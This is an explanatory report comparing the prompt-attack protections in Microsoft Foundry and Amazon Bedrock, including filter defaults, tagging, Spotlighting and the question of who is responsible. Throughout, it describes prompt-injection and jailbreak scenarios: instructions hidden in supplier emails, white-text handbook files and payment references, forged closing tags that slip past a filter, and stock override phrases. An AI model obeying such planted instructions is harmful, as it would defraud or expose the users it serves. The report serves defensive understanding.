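# Built-in protections against adversarial attacks on hosted machine learning models

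## What a hosted model is and how it can be attacked

A hosted model is a machine learning model that runs on a cloud provider's servers and that customers reach through an interface. The customer sends an input, such as a photograph or a question, and gets an output back. The customer never receives the model's weights, which are the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. The cloud provider is the company that runs the service, such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, or a model developer such as OpenAI that sells access to its own models. The customer is the organisation that builds an application on the model or subscribes to a finished one, and the application usually has its own users.

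Attackers can target a hosted model as they would any web service, by stealing passwords or flooding it with traffic. They can also exploit the fact that the model learned its behaviour from data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks of this second kind by what the attacker wants, controls and knows. They include adversarial inputs, prompt injection and membership inference, none of which requires breaking into a server.

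### The path of a request

Suppose a retailer runs a customer service chatbot on a hosted language model, and a shopper asks it about recent orders. *Securing generative AI*, a 2024 guide from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), divides such a request into six steps. The application receives the shopper's prompt, may fetch data from other systems, and combines the prompt with any data into a longer prompt for the model. The model generates a completion, the application processes it, and the shopper gets the final response. The cloud provider's filters run before and after the model.

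The shopper controls the wording of the question and is supposed to see only the answer. The retailer's application controls nearly everything else on its side of the interface: the model's standing instructions (the system prompt), the order records it fetches, the tools it lets the model call, and the answer before the shopper sees it. But anyone who can write to the sources the application fetches from also controls part of the prompt, because a product review or an incoming email reaches the model in the same stream of text as the retailer's instructions. AWS advises customers to assume that a user can view the whole system prompt, which makes it a poor place for secrets.

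Next the prompt reaches the cloud provider, which can read and block it. Microsoft says that classifiers in Microsoft Foundry, its service for hosted models, check prompts and completions in real time against configured thresholds. Customers can adjust some prompt filters, but others come as part of the model service, and AWS notes that customers usually cannot change those.

A hosted model does not store prompts or completions, and Microsoft calls the models it hosts "stateless" for this reason. If a different company developed the model, that company normally does not see the prompts or completions. AWS's *Data protection* explains that on Amazon Bedrock, which offers models from several developers, Amazon copies each developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer has no access to logs, prompts or completions. Microsoft gives a similar assurance for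 its "Azure Direct Models", which include OpenAI's models.

The cloud provider may keep a copy of prompts and responses. Microsoft looks for recurring content or behaviour that suggests misuse, and can select a sample of a customer's prompts and completions for review, first by AI models and then, if necessary, by authorised employees. On Bedrock, the rule depends on the model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a policy of "zero operator access", except that Amazon keeps all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days unless the customer has an exemption, and its staff may review what a classifier flags. If a customer has set its account to retain nothing, Bedrock refuses its requests to models that require retention, according to AWS's *Data retention*. An earlier version of the same documentation required customers to let AWS share data with the model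 developer before they could use certain models, but the current version states that no such sharing takes place. A customer with confidential prompts therefore has to check the current rule for each model. Customers can also turn on logging of full requests and responses for their own investigations, and they control those logs.

### Three ways to buy AI

The customer's control over this path depends on what it buys. Microsoft divides an AI system into layers for the platform that runs the model, the application built on it, and people's use of that application. Whoever does the work in a layer is generally responsible for it.

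| What the customer buys | Who secures the model | Who secures the application | Who secures its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented infrastructure, on which it runs its own model | Customer (the cloud provider secures the machines) | Customer | Customer |
| A model interface, such as Azure OpenAI or Amazon Bedrock | Mostly the cloud provider; the customer shares in tuning and integration | Customer | Customer |
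| A finished product, such as Microsoft Copilot | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | Customer, through accounts, access rights and data rules |

A customer that rents bare infrastructure holds the weights itself, so only a model interface or a finished product involves a hosted model in the sense used above. AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix* divides uses more finely into five "scopes", from a public chatbot to a model that the customer trains from scratch. The retailer's chatbot falls in the third scope, where the customer builds its own application on somebody else's model. In the fourth, the customer also fine-tunes the model (trains it further on its own data) and so becomes responsible for what that data can reveal.

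Microsoft advises organisations to start with finished products, which require the least expertise and leave them the least to secure. A business that subscribes to a finished application depends on the provider's controls because it cannot add its own inside the application. AWS suggests that it review design documents and ask for independent audit reports instead. Even a model interface can be too rigid. AWS gives the example of a health application that needs anatomical terms which the built-in filter removes. Its developers would probably have to fine-tune or train their own model.

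The cloud industry calls this division of duties shared responsibility. AWS's *Security, Guardrails, and Observability in Amazon Bedrock* assigns "security of the cloud" to the cloud provider and "security in the cloud" to the customer. This division works well for disks and networks, but it is harder to apply to a model, because a weakness in the provider's component causes harm in the customer's application.

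### The attacks

An adversarial input is an altered input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. NIST calls the input an "adversarial example" and the attack "evasion". In one experiment that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers made a classifier misidentify road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate which small change will do the most harm. Without the weights, the attacker has to submit variants and watch the results. This is much easier if the model returns confidence scores, which show how strongly it favours each possible label, because the attacker can see whether a change helped even when the label stays the same. Labels alone are enough, though, and recent techniques for attacking a model through its interface typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Real attackers may use neither method. Among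 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain, researchers identified 100 adversarial ones, made with simple tricks such as cropping and blurring.

Prompt injection exploits the way an application built on a language model combines untrusted text with its own instructions in a single prompt. In the direct form, the attacker is the user and needs only the ability to send queries. For example, a shopper might tell a retailer's chatbot to treat them as a different customer and list that customer's orders. In the indirect form, the attacker plants instructions in a document, web page or tool result that the model will read, and does not have to query the model. The user is often the victim, as when an email contains text that makes a mail assistant forward the user's private messages to the attacker.

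A jailbreak is also an attack by the user, aimed at the restrictions on what the model may produce. For example, a user might put a request for dangerous instructions inside a role-play, hoping that the model will not refuse. The boundary between jailbreaks and direct prompt injection is blurry because both use the same techniques. In *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) criticize NIST's taxonomy for listing identical attacks under several headings because it sorts them by the attacker's objective. They instead sort attacks by technique into eleven types, one of which includes both direct and indirect prompt injection. Distinguishing direct from indirect injection is still useful to defenders, because a filter that inspects only what the user types will miss an instruction in a document.

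Responsibility for stopping prompt injection is less settled than the shared responsibility formula implies. AWS's *Prompt injection security* assigns it to the customer and compares the problem to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In that comparison, the database company supplies a secure engine and the customer must write safe queries. The comparison has some merit, since Vassilev and colleagues also trace both attacks to the mixing of data with instructions. But programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately, and language models have no equivalent. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in December 2025 that a language model "inherently does not distinguish between" data and instructions, and that detecting injections, training models to resist them and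 marking text as data all try to impose a distinction that the model lacks. It prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", an assistant with real authority that an outsider can talk into misusing it. According to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*, the agency thinks the SQL comparison itself puts systems at risk.

The NCSC has the stronger argument. Amazon's list of measures includes removing special characters from user input, which does little against an attack in plain English. AWS concedes elsewhere that, for the same reason, web application firewalls do not stop prompt injection, and it tells customers to plan as though such an attack can succeed.

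Membership inference is an attack on privacy. The attacker already has a record, such as a patient's data, and wants to know whether it was in the model's training set. If the training set came from a study of people with a rare disease, a yes reveals the diagnosis. The simplest version uses the fact that training pushes down the model's error, or loss, on the records it learns from. The attacker measures the loss on the record in question and guesses that it was in the training set if

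loss(record) < τ,

where the threshold τ is the average loss on training examples. For a classifier, the loss is commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so an interface that returns confidence scores hands the attacker most of the calculation. Vassilev and colleagues list versions that manage with labels alone. Nothing visibly goes wrong during such an attack: the queries can be ordinary ones and the answers correct.

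### How hosting changes the defence

An attacker does not have the weights of a hosted model, so they cannot use them to calculate harmful inputs directly. If the cloud provider offers fine-tuning, however, an attacker can use it to remove the model's refusals, as Vassilev and colleagues point out. Without fine-tuning, the attacker can only send queries, which the cloud provider can count. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), guidance for security reviews at Microsoft, recommended limiting the rate of queries, setting a minimum time between calls, and returning no more information than the caller needs. The cloud provider can also improve a filter once for all the applications that use it.

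An attack that works on one model often works on another, so an attacker can get around query counting by developing the attack on a model with public weights and then sending the finished attack to the hosted one. Marshall and colleagues warn that the probing then happens offline and may leave no discernible traffic. Vassilev and colleagues report the same kind of transfer for prompts that defeat language models.

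The customer gives up some tools that it would have with its own model. It cannot retrain a hosted model on adversarial inputs unless the cloud provider offers fine-tuning, and it cannot test the model against an attacker who knows the weights, which is the worst case that researchers use to judge a defence. The cloud provider, however, does not know what the application is for. A request to forward a message to an outside address is routine for a mail assistant and alarming in a chatbot that looks up orders, but both may pass through the same filter. The model also cannot determine which shopper may see which order because, as AWS points out, it has no access control over the data in its prompt. Rate limits are less effective than they sound because the attacker may be one of thousands of users behind a single customer account, and often only the customer can tell those users apart.

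### Where a control can sit

Cryptographers can prove some of their methods secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues note that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine learning algorithms, and that most defences are used because they appear to work. This is a good reason to use more than one defence, and there are five places to put them.

- Training. The model developer can include adversarial inputs with their correct labels in the training data, or teach a language model to rank the application's instructions above text in a document. It can also apply differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one training record can change what the model reveals. Adversarial training usually costs some accuracy on ordinary inputs. The customer has a say here only if it fine-tunes the model.
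- Input. A prompt filter can reject a suspicious request before the model processes it, and the application can mark which parts of a prompt come from outside. Both the cloud provider and the customer can work at this point, but only the customer knows where each piece of text came from.
- Output. A second filter can check the answer, and the interface can withhold confidence scores. Filters that are themselves language models are open to attack too, and may fail on the same inputs as the model they guard.
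- Account. The cloud provider can limit queries, look for patterns of abuse and suspend a customer. AWS reserves the right to cut off a customer that breaks its terms or does not answer its questions. The customer can do the same to its own users, and AWS recommends that it keep them from calling the model directly.
- The application's permissions. The customer decides what data the model receives and what actions it can trigger. Tight permissions limit the damage even when an injection succeeds and no filter has recognised it.

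In the retailer's chatbot, the application sends the shopper's verified identity with every call to the order system, which returns only that shopper's orders. A shopper who persuades the model to request someone else's orders gets nothing, because the order system takes the shopper's identity from the application, not the model. Similarly, if the customer record contains an internal fraud score, AWS considers it safest to remove the score before the prompt reaches the model, rather than instruct the model to keep it secret.

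## Microsoft Foundry: which prompt filters are on by default

Microsoft Foundry screens prompts for attacks with two filters called Prompt Shields. One checks what the user types, and the other checks documents, such as emails and web pages, that the application passes to the model. In June 2026, the default settings for OpenAI's models included only the filter for user input. A customer whose application reads outside text therefore has to turn on the document filter and mark that text so the filter can find it.

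### How Prompt Shields works

Both filters are classifiers that run separately from the language model. The user-prompt check, formerly called "jailbreak risk detection", is meant to stop users from getting around the application's instructions or the model's safety training. The document check is meant to stop indirect prompt injection, where the attacker is a third party.

The user-prompt check covers four classes of attack:

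- attempts to change the rules, such as telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions
- a made-up conversation inside a single message, meant to confuse the model about what it has already agreed to
- role-play in which the model takes on a persona without restrictions
- encoding, where the user moves the conversation into a cipher or another format to get around the rules.

Some of these classes are broad. Microsoft's examples of attacks include a request to talk only in URL encoding, which a web developer might make for innocent reasons. The role-play class also includes prompts that attribute emotions or opinions to the system, so a company that runs a companion chatbot should probably expect false alarms.

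The document check covers the same four classes and six more, which Microsoft defines by the hidden instruction's purpose: manipulating information, gaining access to systems, stealing or altering data, making the model unusable, committing fraud, and spreading malware. In Microsoft's example, a document contains an instruction to announce on the company blog that the company's security has been breached. This instruction does not look like a jailbreak. A manager could legitimately give it to an assistant, and it is an attack only because it came from a document.

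Foundry can apply filters at up to four places, which Microsoft calls intervention points: the user's input, a call to a tool, the tool's response, and the final output. The user-prompt check runs on user input. The document check can run on user input and on tool responses, but checking tool responses is a preview feature available only for agents (applications where the model decides which tools to call). According to Microsoft's configuration guide, the user-prompt check examines only the latest user message in a multi-turn conversation, and each intervention point adds roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds of delay.

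Each check returns two true-or-false values, "detected" and "filtered". If "detected" is true and "filtered" is false, the classifier recognised an attack but the request still went through. This happens when the customer has set the check to annotate. The developer then has to write code that reads the annotation and acts on it, which can, for example, log the event, drop the suspicious document or ask a person. Without that code, the check gives no protection. If the check is set to block, which is the only option for agents, the application gets an error instead of an answer.

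Customers cannot adjust the checks' sensitivity. Foundry's filters for hate or violence have severity thresholds, but Microsoft lists none for prompt attacks. A customer with too many false positives can switch from blocking to annotating, or exempt sources it trusts. Microsoft also suggests reviewing which subtypes of attack cause the false positives, but the two returned values do not identify the subtype, so someone has to infer it by reading the prompts.

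### The default settings

Microsoft's documentation of June 2026 gives these defaults for OpenAI's models in Foundry:

| Protection | What it works on | Default |
|---|---|---|
| User-prompt check | The latest user message | On for text, vision, image generation and audio models |
| Document check | Documents that the application tags, and tool responses in agents | Not in the default list |
| Spotlighting | Documents, which it re-encodes before the model reads them | Off |

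The defaults do not apply to Whisper, a speech transcription model. For the other models, they also include filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm.

Microsoft calls a set of filters and their settings a guardrail, and customers cannot edit the default one. To add the document check, a customer creates a new guardrail, selects document attacks as a risk, chooses where to scan and whether to block, and assigns the guardrail to its model. This takes a few minutes in Foundry's web portal but requires the Foundry Account Owner role, which the application's developer may not have.

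A custom guardrail can also be weaker than the default. Customers need Microsoft's approval to delete the filters for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. Microsoft does not list the user-prompt check among these filters, so customers can apparently leave that check out.

### An example: summarising supplier emails

Suppose a manufacturer builds a tool that summarises emails from its suppliers, using an OpenAI model in Foundry with the default filter settings. A purchasing clerk asks for a summary of the week's emails about steel deliveries, and the application puts the clerk's request and the emails into a single user message. One email is from a fraudster, who has added a line instructing any AI system that reads it to report that the supplier's bank details have changed.

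By default, the filters screen for attacks by the clerk. If the clerk tells the model to drop its rules, the user-prompt check may recognise the attempt and block it. But the clerk has little to gain from jailbreaking an email summariser. The more likely attacker is the fraudster, whose line falls into the classes of fraud and manipulated information, which only the document check covers. Because that check is off by default, the clerk may get a summary that lists a new account number among the accurate delivery dates.

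The manufacturer does get some accidental protection. Because the application pasted the emails into the latest user message, the user-prompt check examines them together with the clerk's question. It could catch a crude email that tells the model to ignore its instructions. If the developer had put the emails in the system message, as one of Microsoft's formatting examples does, the check would not examine them. The developer may have chosen the layout for reasons unrelated to security.

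When Microsoft made both checks generally available, it explained indirect attacks with a similar example, an email assistant that can read messages but not write them.

Besides turning on the document check, the developer must put a documents tag around each email, because the check examines only tagged text, and escape special characters so that Foundry can parse the text. Attachments go unscreened unless they are tagged too. Microsoft's guide recommends interface version 2024-02-01 for production systems, but 2024-04-01-preview or later for detecting indirect attacks. A developer who follows only the general recommendation could end up without the check.

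The best argument for leaving the document check off by default is that it requires tags. Foundry receives the prompt as a block of text and, without tags, cannot identify which part was an email. If Microsoft turned the check on for everyone, customers who did not tag their documents would have a false sense of security and no added protection.

This argument does not work for agents. If the manufacturer rebuilt its tool as an agent that opens the mailbox itself, the emails would reach Foundry already identified as tool responses. Microsoft maintains that guardrails should fit each agent's purpose, which a single default would not do. That makes sense for violent content, where a crime novelist's assistant needs looser settings than a school tutor, but less sense for hidden instructions, which hardly any application benefits from obeying. Some agents would set off the check all day, such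 as one that sorts reported phishing emails, but their owners could turn it off.

An agent without its own guardrail inherits its model's guardrail. Once the customer assigns the agent a guardrail, that guardrail completely replaces the model's. The manufacturer could turn on the document check for its model, later give the agent a new guardrail to adjust the violence filter, and lose the document check without noticing. Foundry's guardrails cover only agents built in its own Agent Service, not other agents the customer has registered with Foundry.

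### Spotlighting

The document check can only stop an instruction that the classifier recognises. Spotlighting does not try to recognise attacks. It changes the form of every document so that the model can tell the document apart from its instructions. It works as follows:

1. The application sends the prompt and identifies the documents in it.
2. Foundry converts each document to base-64, a standard encoding that can write any data with 64 ordinary characters. "Pay now", for example, becomes "UGF5IG5vdw==".
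3. Foundry adds formatting to indicate that the encoded text deserves less trust than the system prompt and the user's message, which stay in plain text.
4. The model decodes the document and does its task. If the document contains an instruction, it has arrived in a form that the application's real instructions never take, so the model is less likely to follow it.

A weakness of putting a pair of markers around a document is that they may be thousands of words away from the hidden instruction. Encoding the document changes every character, and Microsoft describes the result as "a continuous signal of provenance".

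In the research behind the feature, Microsoft tested a family of such techniques on OpenAI's GPT models of the time. The share of indirect injections that succeeded fell from over 50% to below 2%, and the models still did their tasks as well as before. These results do not measure how well the Foundry feature works on current models. Even at a 2% success rate, a fraudster who sends 1,000 emails would succeed about 20 times, and emails cost almost nothing to send. The NCSC's objection to marking text as data also applies to Spotlighting.

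Microsoft does not charge for Spotlighting itself. The customer pays through longer prompts, because base-64 uses four characters for every three bytes of the original. A document of n bytes grows to

encoded length = 4 × ⌈n / 3⌉ characters,

so a 9,000-byte email becomes 12,000 characters long. Cloud providers bill by the token, a unit of text that is often a whole common word, and the number of tokens probably grows by more than a third because encoded text contains no common words. Large documents can exceed the model's input limit. Occasionally the model also mentions base-64 in its answer, which would puzzle a purchasing clerk. Microsoft suggests telling the model in the system prompt not to do this.

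Compatibility is a bigger limitation. Spotlighting works only for models that customers call through the Chat Completions API. It does not work for agents, which often read more outside text than other applications and can act on what they read. Microsoft announced Spotlighting at its Build conference in 2025, and the feature was still in preview a year later.

### Models from other developers

Foundry's catalogue also includes models that neither Microsoft nor OpenAI developed. Whether the default filters cover one of them depends mainly on who sells it. The guardrail system applies to models "sold by Azure", Microsoft's cloud business. According to Microsoft, these include models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Black Forest Labs, as well as Grok. A second group, which Microsoft lists as coming from partners and community, includes Anthropic's Claude, models from Cohere and Stability AI,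 some models from Meta and Mistral, and several of Microsoft's own Phi models. Because some developers have models in both groups, a customer has to look up the specific model.

The gap is clearest for Claude models. In May 2026 Microsoft stated that Foundry provides no built-in content filtering for them at deployment, and it advised customers to configure their own. If the manufacturer replaced its OpenAI model with Claude and changed nothing else, it would lose the user-prompt check as well. Microsoft notes that Claude Fable 5 has additional classifiers on its inputs and outputs, but these enforce policies on dual-use content (material with both legitimate and harmful uses) and are no substitute for a check on supplier emails. When the classifiers refuse a request, Foundry reports the request as successful and adds a refusal marker, so an application that watches only for errors will miss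 the refusal.

Claude has since become generally available in Foundry. Anthropic operates the model on Microsoft's infrastructure. In its announcement, Microsoft emphasises that customers keep Azure's controls for sign-in, access and billing, but does not mention Prompt Shields. A customer could easily assume that "Azure-native controls" include the prompt filters that come with OpenAI's models. Microsoft also says that it has not evaluated Anthropic's models, or open models from the Hugging Face and Fireworks AI collections, against its own standards for responsible AI.

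Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about the other developers' models that Microsoft does sell. According to one page for the older Foundry portal, the defaults, including the user-prompt check, apply to all models except audio models such as Whisper. Another page for the same portal, *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*, covers models in "serverless" deployments, where customers pay by usage. It lists only the four categories of harmful content as defaults and does not mention prompt attacks. It also states that the filters do not run if the customer calls such a model through an interface other than Microsoft's Model Inference API.

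Microsoft says the filters apply only to text for two of Meta's Llama 3.2 models that accept images. Any instruction printed on a supplier's scanned invoice would therefore reach those models unscreened.

Customers can resolve much of this uncertainty with a test. Foundry can return its filter results with the model's answer, and an entry named "jailbreak" shows that the user-prompt check ran. Customers should repeat the test whenever they change the model, interface or guardrail.

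### Evidence of evasion and changes since June 2026

In 2025, researchers at Lancaster University and the security company Mindgard found that altered prompts often got past Prompt Shields, but they did not measure whether any harm followed. The model may still refuse such a prompt, and the application may not give the model the means to do damage. But the finding matters for customers who set Prompt Shields to block and assume attacks will be stopped.

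Microsoft's June 2026 page on Prompt Shields does not address the finding or give a detection rate or false positive rate for either check, so customers have to measure these rates on their own traffic. Microsoft (2025) comes closest to an answer by presenting Prompt Shields as one of several layers of defence, along with Spotlighting, limits on data access, user consent requests, and fixed rules that block known ways of leaking data. The manufacturer could add its own fixed rule that staff must confirm any change of bank details by telephone, regardless of what is in the summary.

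The main change since June is that an organisation can now use policies to require jailbreak and indirect-attack protection for its AI systems, according to Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?*, a post of 18 November 2026. A new dashboard shows administrators which models and agents violate a policy. This should help large companies, where a central security team may not know what each developer has switched on. Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*, a directory of security products last updated on 20 November, still lists scanning of tool responses as a preview feature that works only with supported tools.

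Customers still choose whether to apply the new policies, because an administrator has to set the requirement. Developers also still have to do their part. For example, if the manufacturer's security team makes the document check compulsory, the developer of the email summariser still has to tag the emails.

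## Amazon Bedrock: a filter that the customer must attach and tag

Amazon Bedrock also offers a filter for prompt attacks, but unlike the user-prompt check in Microsoft Foundry, it does not run by default. The customer has to create a guardrail (Amazon's and Microsoft's term for a set of filters), turn on the prompt-attack filter in it and attach it to their application. With some of Bedrock's interfaces, the customer also has to tag the text that the filter should check.

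AWS's *Use cases for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists where a guardrail can be applied: calls to a model, agents, queries to a knowledge base (a searchable store of the customer's documents) and single steps in a workflow. For model calls, the developer names the guardrail in each request, so a request that omits it goes unfiltered. Large customers can guard against this by having a central security team enforce a guardrail on every account in their organisation, which is now possible according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026).

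According to AWS, Bedrock checks the input against all of the guardrail's policies in parallel. If any policy blocks the input, the user gets a message the customer wrote in advance instead of an answer from the model.

### What the filter looks for

AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* defines three types of attack:

- jailbreaks, which try to get around the model's own safety training
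- prompt injection, which overrides the developer's instructions, as when the user of a banking application tells the assistant to forget everything and explain how to bake a pizza
- prompt leakage, which tries to extract the system prompt or other confidential settings.

AWS describes all three as things that users type. Its definition of prompt injection is therefore narrower than NIST's, which includes instructions planted in documents. A customer who sees "prompt injection" on the list could expect the filter to cover more than AWS claims.

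The customer chooses how strict the filter is. The classifier rates its confidence that a prompt is an attack as none, low, medium or high, and the filter strength settings use the same four words. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a strength of None blocks nothing, Low blocks only prompts rated high, Medium also blocks those rated medium, and High blocks everything except prompts rated none. A developer might misread Low as blocking prompts rated low, which it actually lets through.

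The customer also decides whether the filter blocks attacks or only detects them. In detect mode, the guardrail reports what it found but lets the prompt through, much like annotation in Foundry. A bank could run a trial in this mode with the filter at High for two weeks, read the flagged prompts, and count how many came from ordinary account holders before it blocks anyone. AWS claims that Guardrails block "up to 88%" of harmful content in text and images, but this figure can't replace a trial because it is a best case for harmful content in general, not a detection rate for prompt attacks.

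Finally, the filter comes in two tiers, Classic and Standard. Classic is the default, according to HKU SPACE's *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a Hong Kong college's copy of Amazon's launch article. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* gives the main differences:

| | Classic | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | English, French, Spanish | More than 60 |
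| Prompt leakage | Not detected | Detected |
| Attacks inside program code, such as comments | No special support | Supported |
| Where the check runs | The customer's own AWS region | Possibly another region |

A German bank that accepts the default tier thus gets a filter that does not support German. The Standard tier is better in almost every respect, but it adds a little delay, and the customer must agree to "cross-Region inference", which lets Bedrock send text to data centres elsewhere for checking. A bank with rules about where its data may go has to look up the possible destinations first. Prompt leakage alone is a weak reason to upgrade, because many people ask a chatbot about its instructions out of curiosity. A customer that follows Amazon's advice to keep secrets out of the system prompt loses little if the chatbot answers.

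### Why the filter needs tags

An attack can look much like a developer's instructions. In an AWS example, the system prompt tells the model that it is a polite, kind and helpful banking assistant. A user then tells the model that it is a chemistry expert and asks for the steps to make sulfuric acid. Both passages give the model a role and a purpose, so a classifier that flags the user's message on that basis may well flag the system prompt too. The filter would then block every request, because every request includes the system prompt.

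Wording alone doesn't determine whether a sentence is an attack. The sentence about the chemistry expert would be a good system prompt for a company that sells chemistry tutoring. It is an attack here because a bank's user typed it, and only the application has that information.

Amazon's solution is for the application to mark the user's text. With InvokeModel, one of Bedrock's interfaces for calling a model, the developer puts that text between an opening and a closing tag. The filter checks the tagged text and skips the system prompt. Each tag consists of a fixed prefix and a suffix that the developer also sends with the request. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* recommends a new random suffix for every request. If the suffix never changed, an attacker could learn it, type the closing tag and put malicious text after it, where the filter would not check it.

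If the developer leaves out the tags, the filter does not check InvokeModel prompts for attacks. This is easy to miss because the guardrail's other filters check the whole prompt when there are no tags. A developer who tests the guardrail with an insult will see it blocked and may conclude that everything works. A better test is to send a crude prompt attack through the finished application.

If a prompt contains any tags, the guardrail checks only the tagged text. A developer who tags only the user's question to get attack detection therefore stops the hate filter from checking the documents in the same prompt.

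Converse, Bedrock's interface for conversations, keeps the system prompt and the messages in separate fields, so Bedrock can tell them apart without tags. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* explains that the guardrail checks all text in the messages and skips the system prompt. Developers can change this by wrapping text in a block called guardContent. The two interfaces compare as follows for prompt attacks:

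| Text in the request | InvokeModel | Converse |
|---|---|---|
| User's question, nothing marked | Not checked | Checked |
| User's question, marked | Checked | Checked |
| System prompt | Only if marked | Only if marked |
| Document in the user's message, nothing marked | Not checked | Checked |
| Document in the user's message, only the question marked | Not checked | Not checked |

Converse is safer for a developer who might forget the tags. But as the last row shows, if there is a guardContent block anywhere in the messages, the guardrail skips whatever the developer has not wrapped. A developer who wraps only the newest question, perhaps to save money, leaves everything else unchecked. Bedrock's optional trace can reveal this because it shows how many characters the guardrail checked. In Amazon's sample, the guardrail checked 39 of a message's 72 characters.

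### Retrieved documents and tool results

Customers can have the filter check retrieved documents. However, AWS suggests that an application may need to tag only the user's question for checking if its search results come from trusted sources, since checking less text is faster and cheaper.

A company's own documents may not deserve that trust. AWS's *Safeguard your generative AI workloads from prompt injections* describes a chatbot that answers employees' questions about company policy. Someone uploads a file titled "Employee Handbook Supplement" to the company's document system, with hidden instructions in white text on a white background to disclose everyone's salary. Later a colleague asks an innocent question about pay, and the chatbot retrieves the file. A developer could easily have classed that document system as trusted. It would be safer to tag any document that many people can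 edit, and then to test whether the filter catches hidden instructions, because Amazon defines prompt attacks as something users type.

Tool results are harder to cover. In Converse, a guardrail attached to the model call does not check tool results, tool descriptions, or the arguments that the model passes to tools. Suppose the banking assistant has a tool that lists recent payments. A stranger sends the account holder one cent and writes an instruction to the model in the payment reference. When the account holder asks about this week's payments, the tool returns the reference and the model reads the instruction, which the guardrail has not checked.

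The bank can close this gap with its own code. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* shows how to run a guardrail separately from the model when a request comes in, before the agent calls a tool, and after the tool returns a result. For the bank, the check after the tool call would examine the payment reference and, if the guardrail flagged it, replace it with an error message.

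Amazon's sample code submits tool results as "output", so Bedrock applies the guardrail's output policies to them. However, the interface settings that Amazon documents for the prompt-attack filter all concern input. A bank that copies the sample may therefore screen payment references for hate speech and personal data but not for injected instructions. It should test this or submit the references as input.

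Amazon added two more options in June 2026. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes an interface that can check text at any point, including after a tool call, and returns a score s between 0 and 1. It never blocks anything. The developer has to choose a threshold t and write the rule, for example

block the tool result if s ≥ t.

A lower t catches more attacks but causes more false alarms, so the bank needs examples of both attacks and harmless text to set it. The other option puts guardrails into AgentCore, Amazon's newer service for running agents. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) explains that these checks run at a gateway between the agent and its tools, outside the agent's code. A security team therefore does not have to rely on every developer to add the checks, but they presumably do not cover tools that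 the agent reaches by another route.

A preview from 29 November 2026 gives the filter more context. According to AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds session-aware guardrails in gated preview* (2026), the application can send its system prompt and the earlier turns of a conversation along with the text to be checked. This should reduce false alarms, such as when a programmer tells a coding agent to ignore generated files, and help the filter catch attacks that span several turns or hide in tool results. Only customers Amazon has approved can use the preview, in two US regions.

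### Whose job is it to prevent prompt injection?

AWS takes responsibility for its data centres, its networks and the Bedrock service itself, but says that "preventing vulnerabilities like prompt injection lies with the customer". It supports this by comparing prompt injection to SQL injection.

That division of duties works for databases because parameterised queries solve the problem. Suppose a bank's website looks up a balance by the name that a visitor types. If the program pastes the name into the command, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can change what the command does. With a parameterised query, the program first sends a command with a gap in it:

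`SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE owner = ?`

The database works out the structure of this command, and the program supplies the name separately. If the visitor types SQL, the database searches for an account owner with that text as a name and finds none.

Language models have no such gap to fill. David C explains in the NCSC article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. If a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it, the request and the hidden sentence are both just preceding text.

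AWS compares prompt templates, which confine the user's text to a fixed slot, to parameterised queries. But the slot exists only in the application, and the model receives the template and the user's text as a single sequence of tokens. David C accepts that putting outside text in XML tags can still make attacks harder, but warns customers to distrust any product that claims to "stop" attacks.

The history of SQL injection also suggests that suppliers have a role in preventing attacks. According to David C, these attacks peaked around 2010, when few websites had protected themselves, and a decade of breaches led to better defaults and methods. Suppliers set the defaults in databases and programming tools, as Amazon does in Bedrock. Amazon could have made InvokeModel reject a request that has the prompt-attack filter switched on but contains no tags.

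Amazon's position is much stronger on what an application may do. Only the bank knows that its assistant may show balances but may not raise an overdraft limit, or which employees may read its strategic plans. AWS recommends running the application with the user's own permissions, so that a user who convinces the assistant that they are an executive still cannot read the plans. Amazon could not set those permissions for the bank, and if it treated talk of chemistry as suspicious for all customers, it would break the chemistry tutor.

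David C's recommendations support this part of Amazon's case. They put more weight on fixed rules that constrain what the system can do than on keeping malicious text away from the model, and the customer has to build those rules. In one simple version, a model that reads someone's text keeps only the privileges that the writer would have. For instance, the banking assistant could not make transfers while it was reading payment references from strangers.

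Most of the work therefore falls to the customer, as Amazon says, but Amazon is wrong to call it prevention. A Bedrock customer who follows all of Amazon's advice will suffer fewer successful injections and less damage from each, but some may still succeed.

### What customers can do fully

AWS lists the customer's duties on Bedrock. They vary a good deal in how far a customer can fulfil them.

| Duty | Can the customer carry it out fully? |
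|---|---|
| Validate and clean user input | Yes for fixed formats, such as account numbers; no for ordinary sentences |
| Use parameterised queries and avoid pasting input into commands | Yes for databases; no for prompts |
| Grant only the permissions that the application needs | Yes |
| Test regularly for prompt injection | It can run the tests, but passing them does not prove safety |
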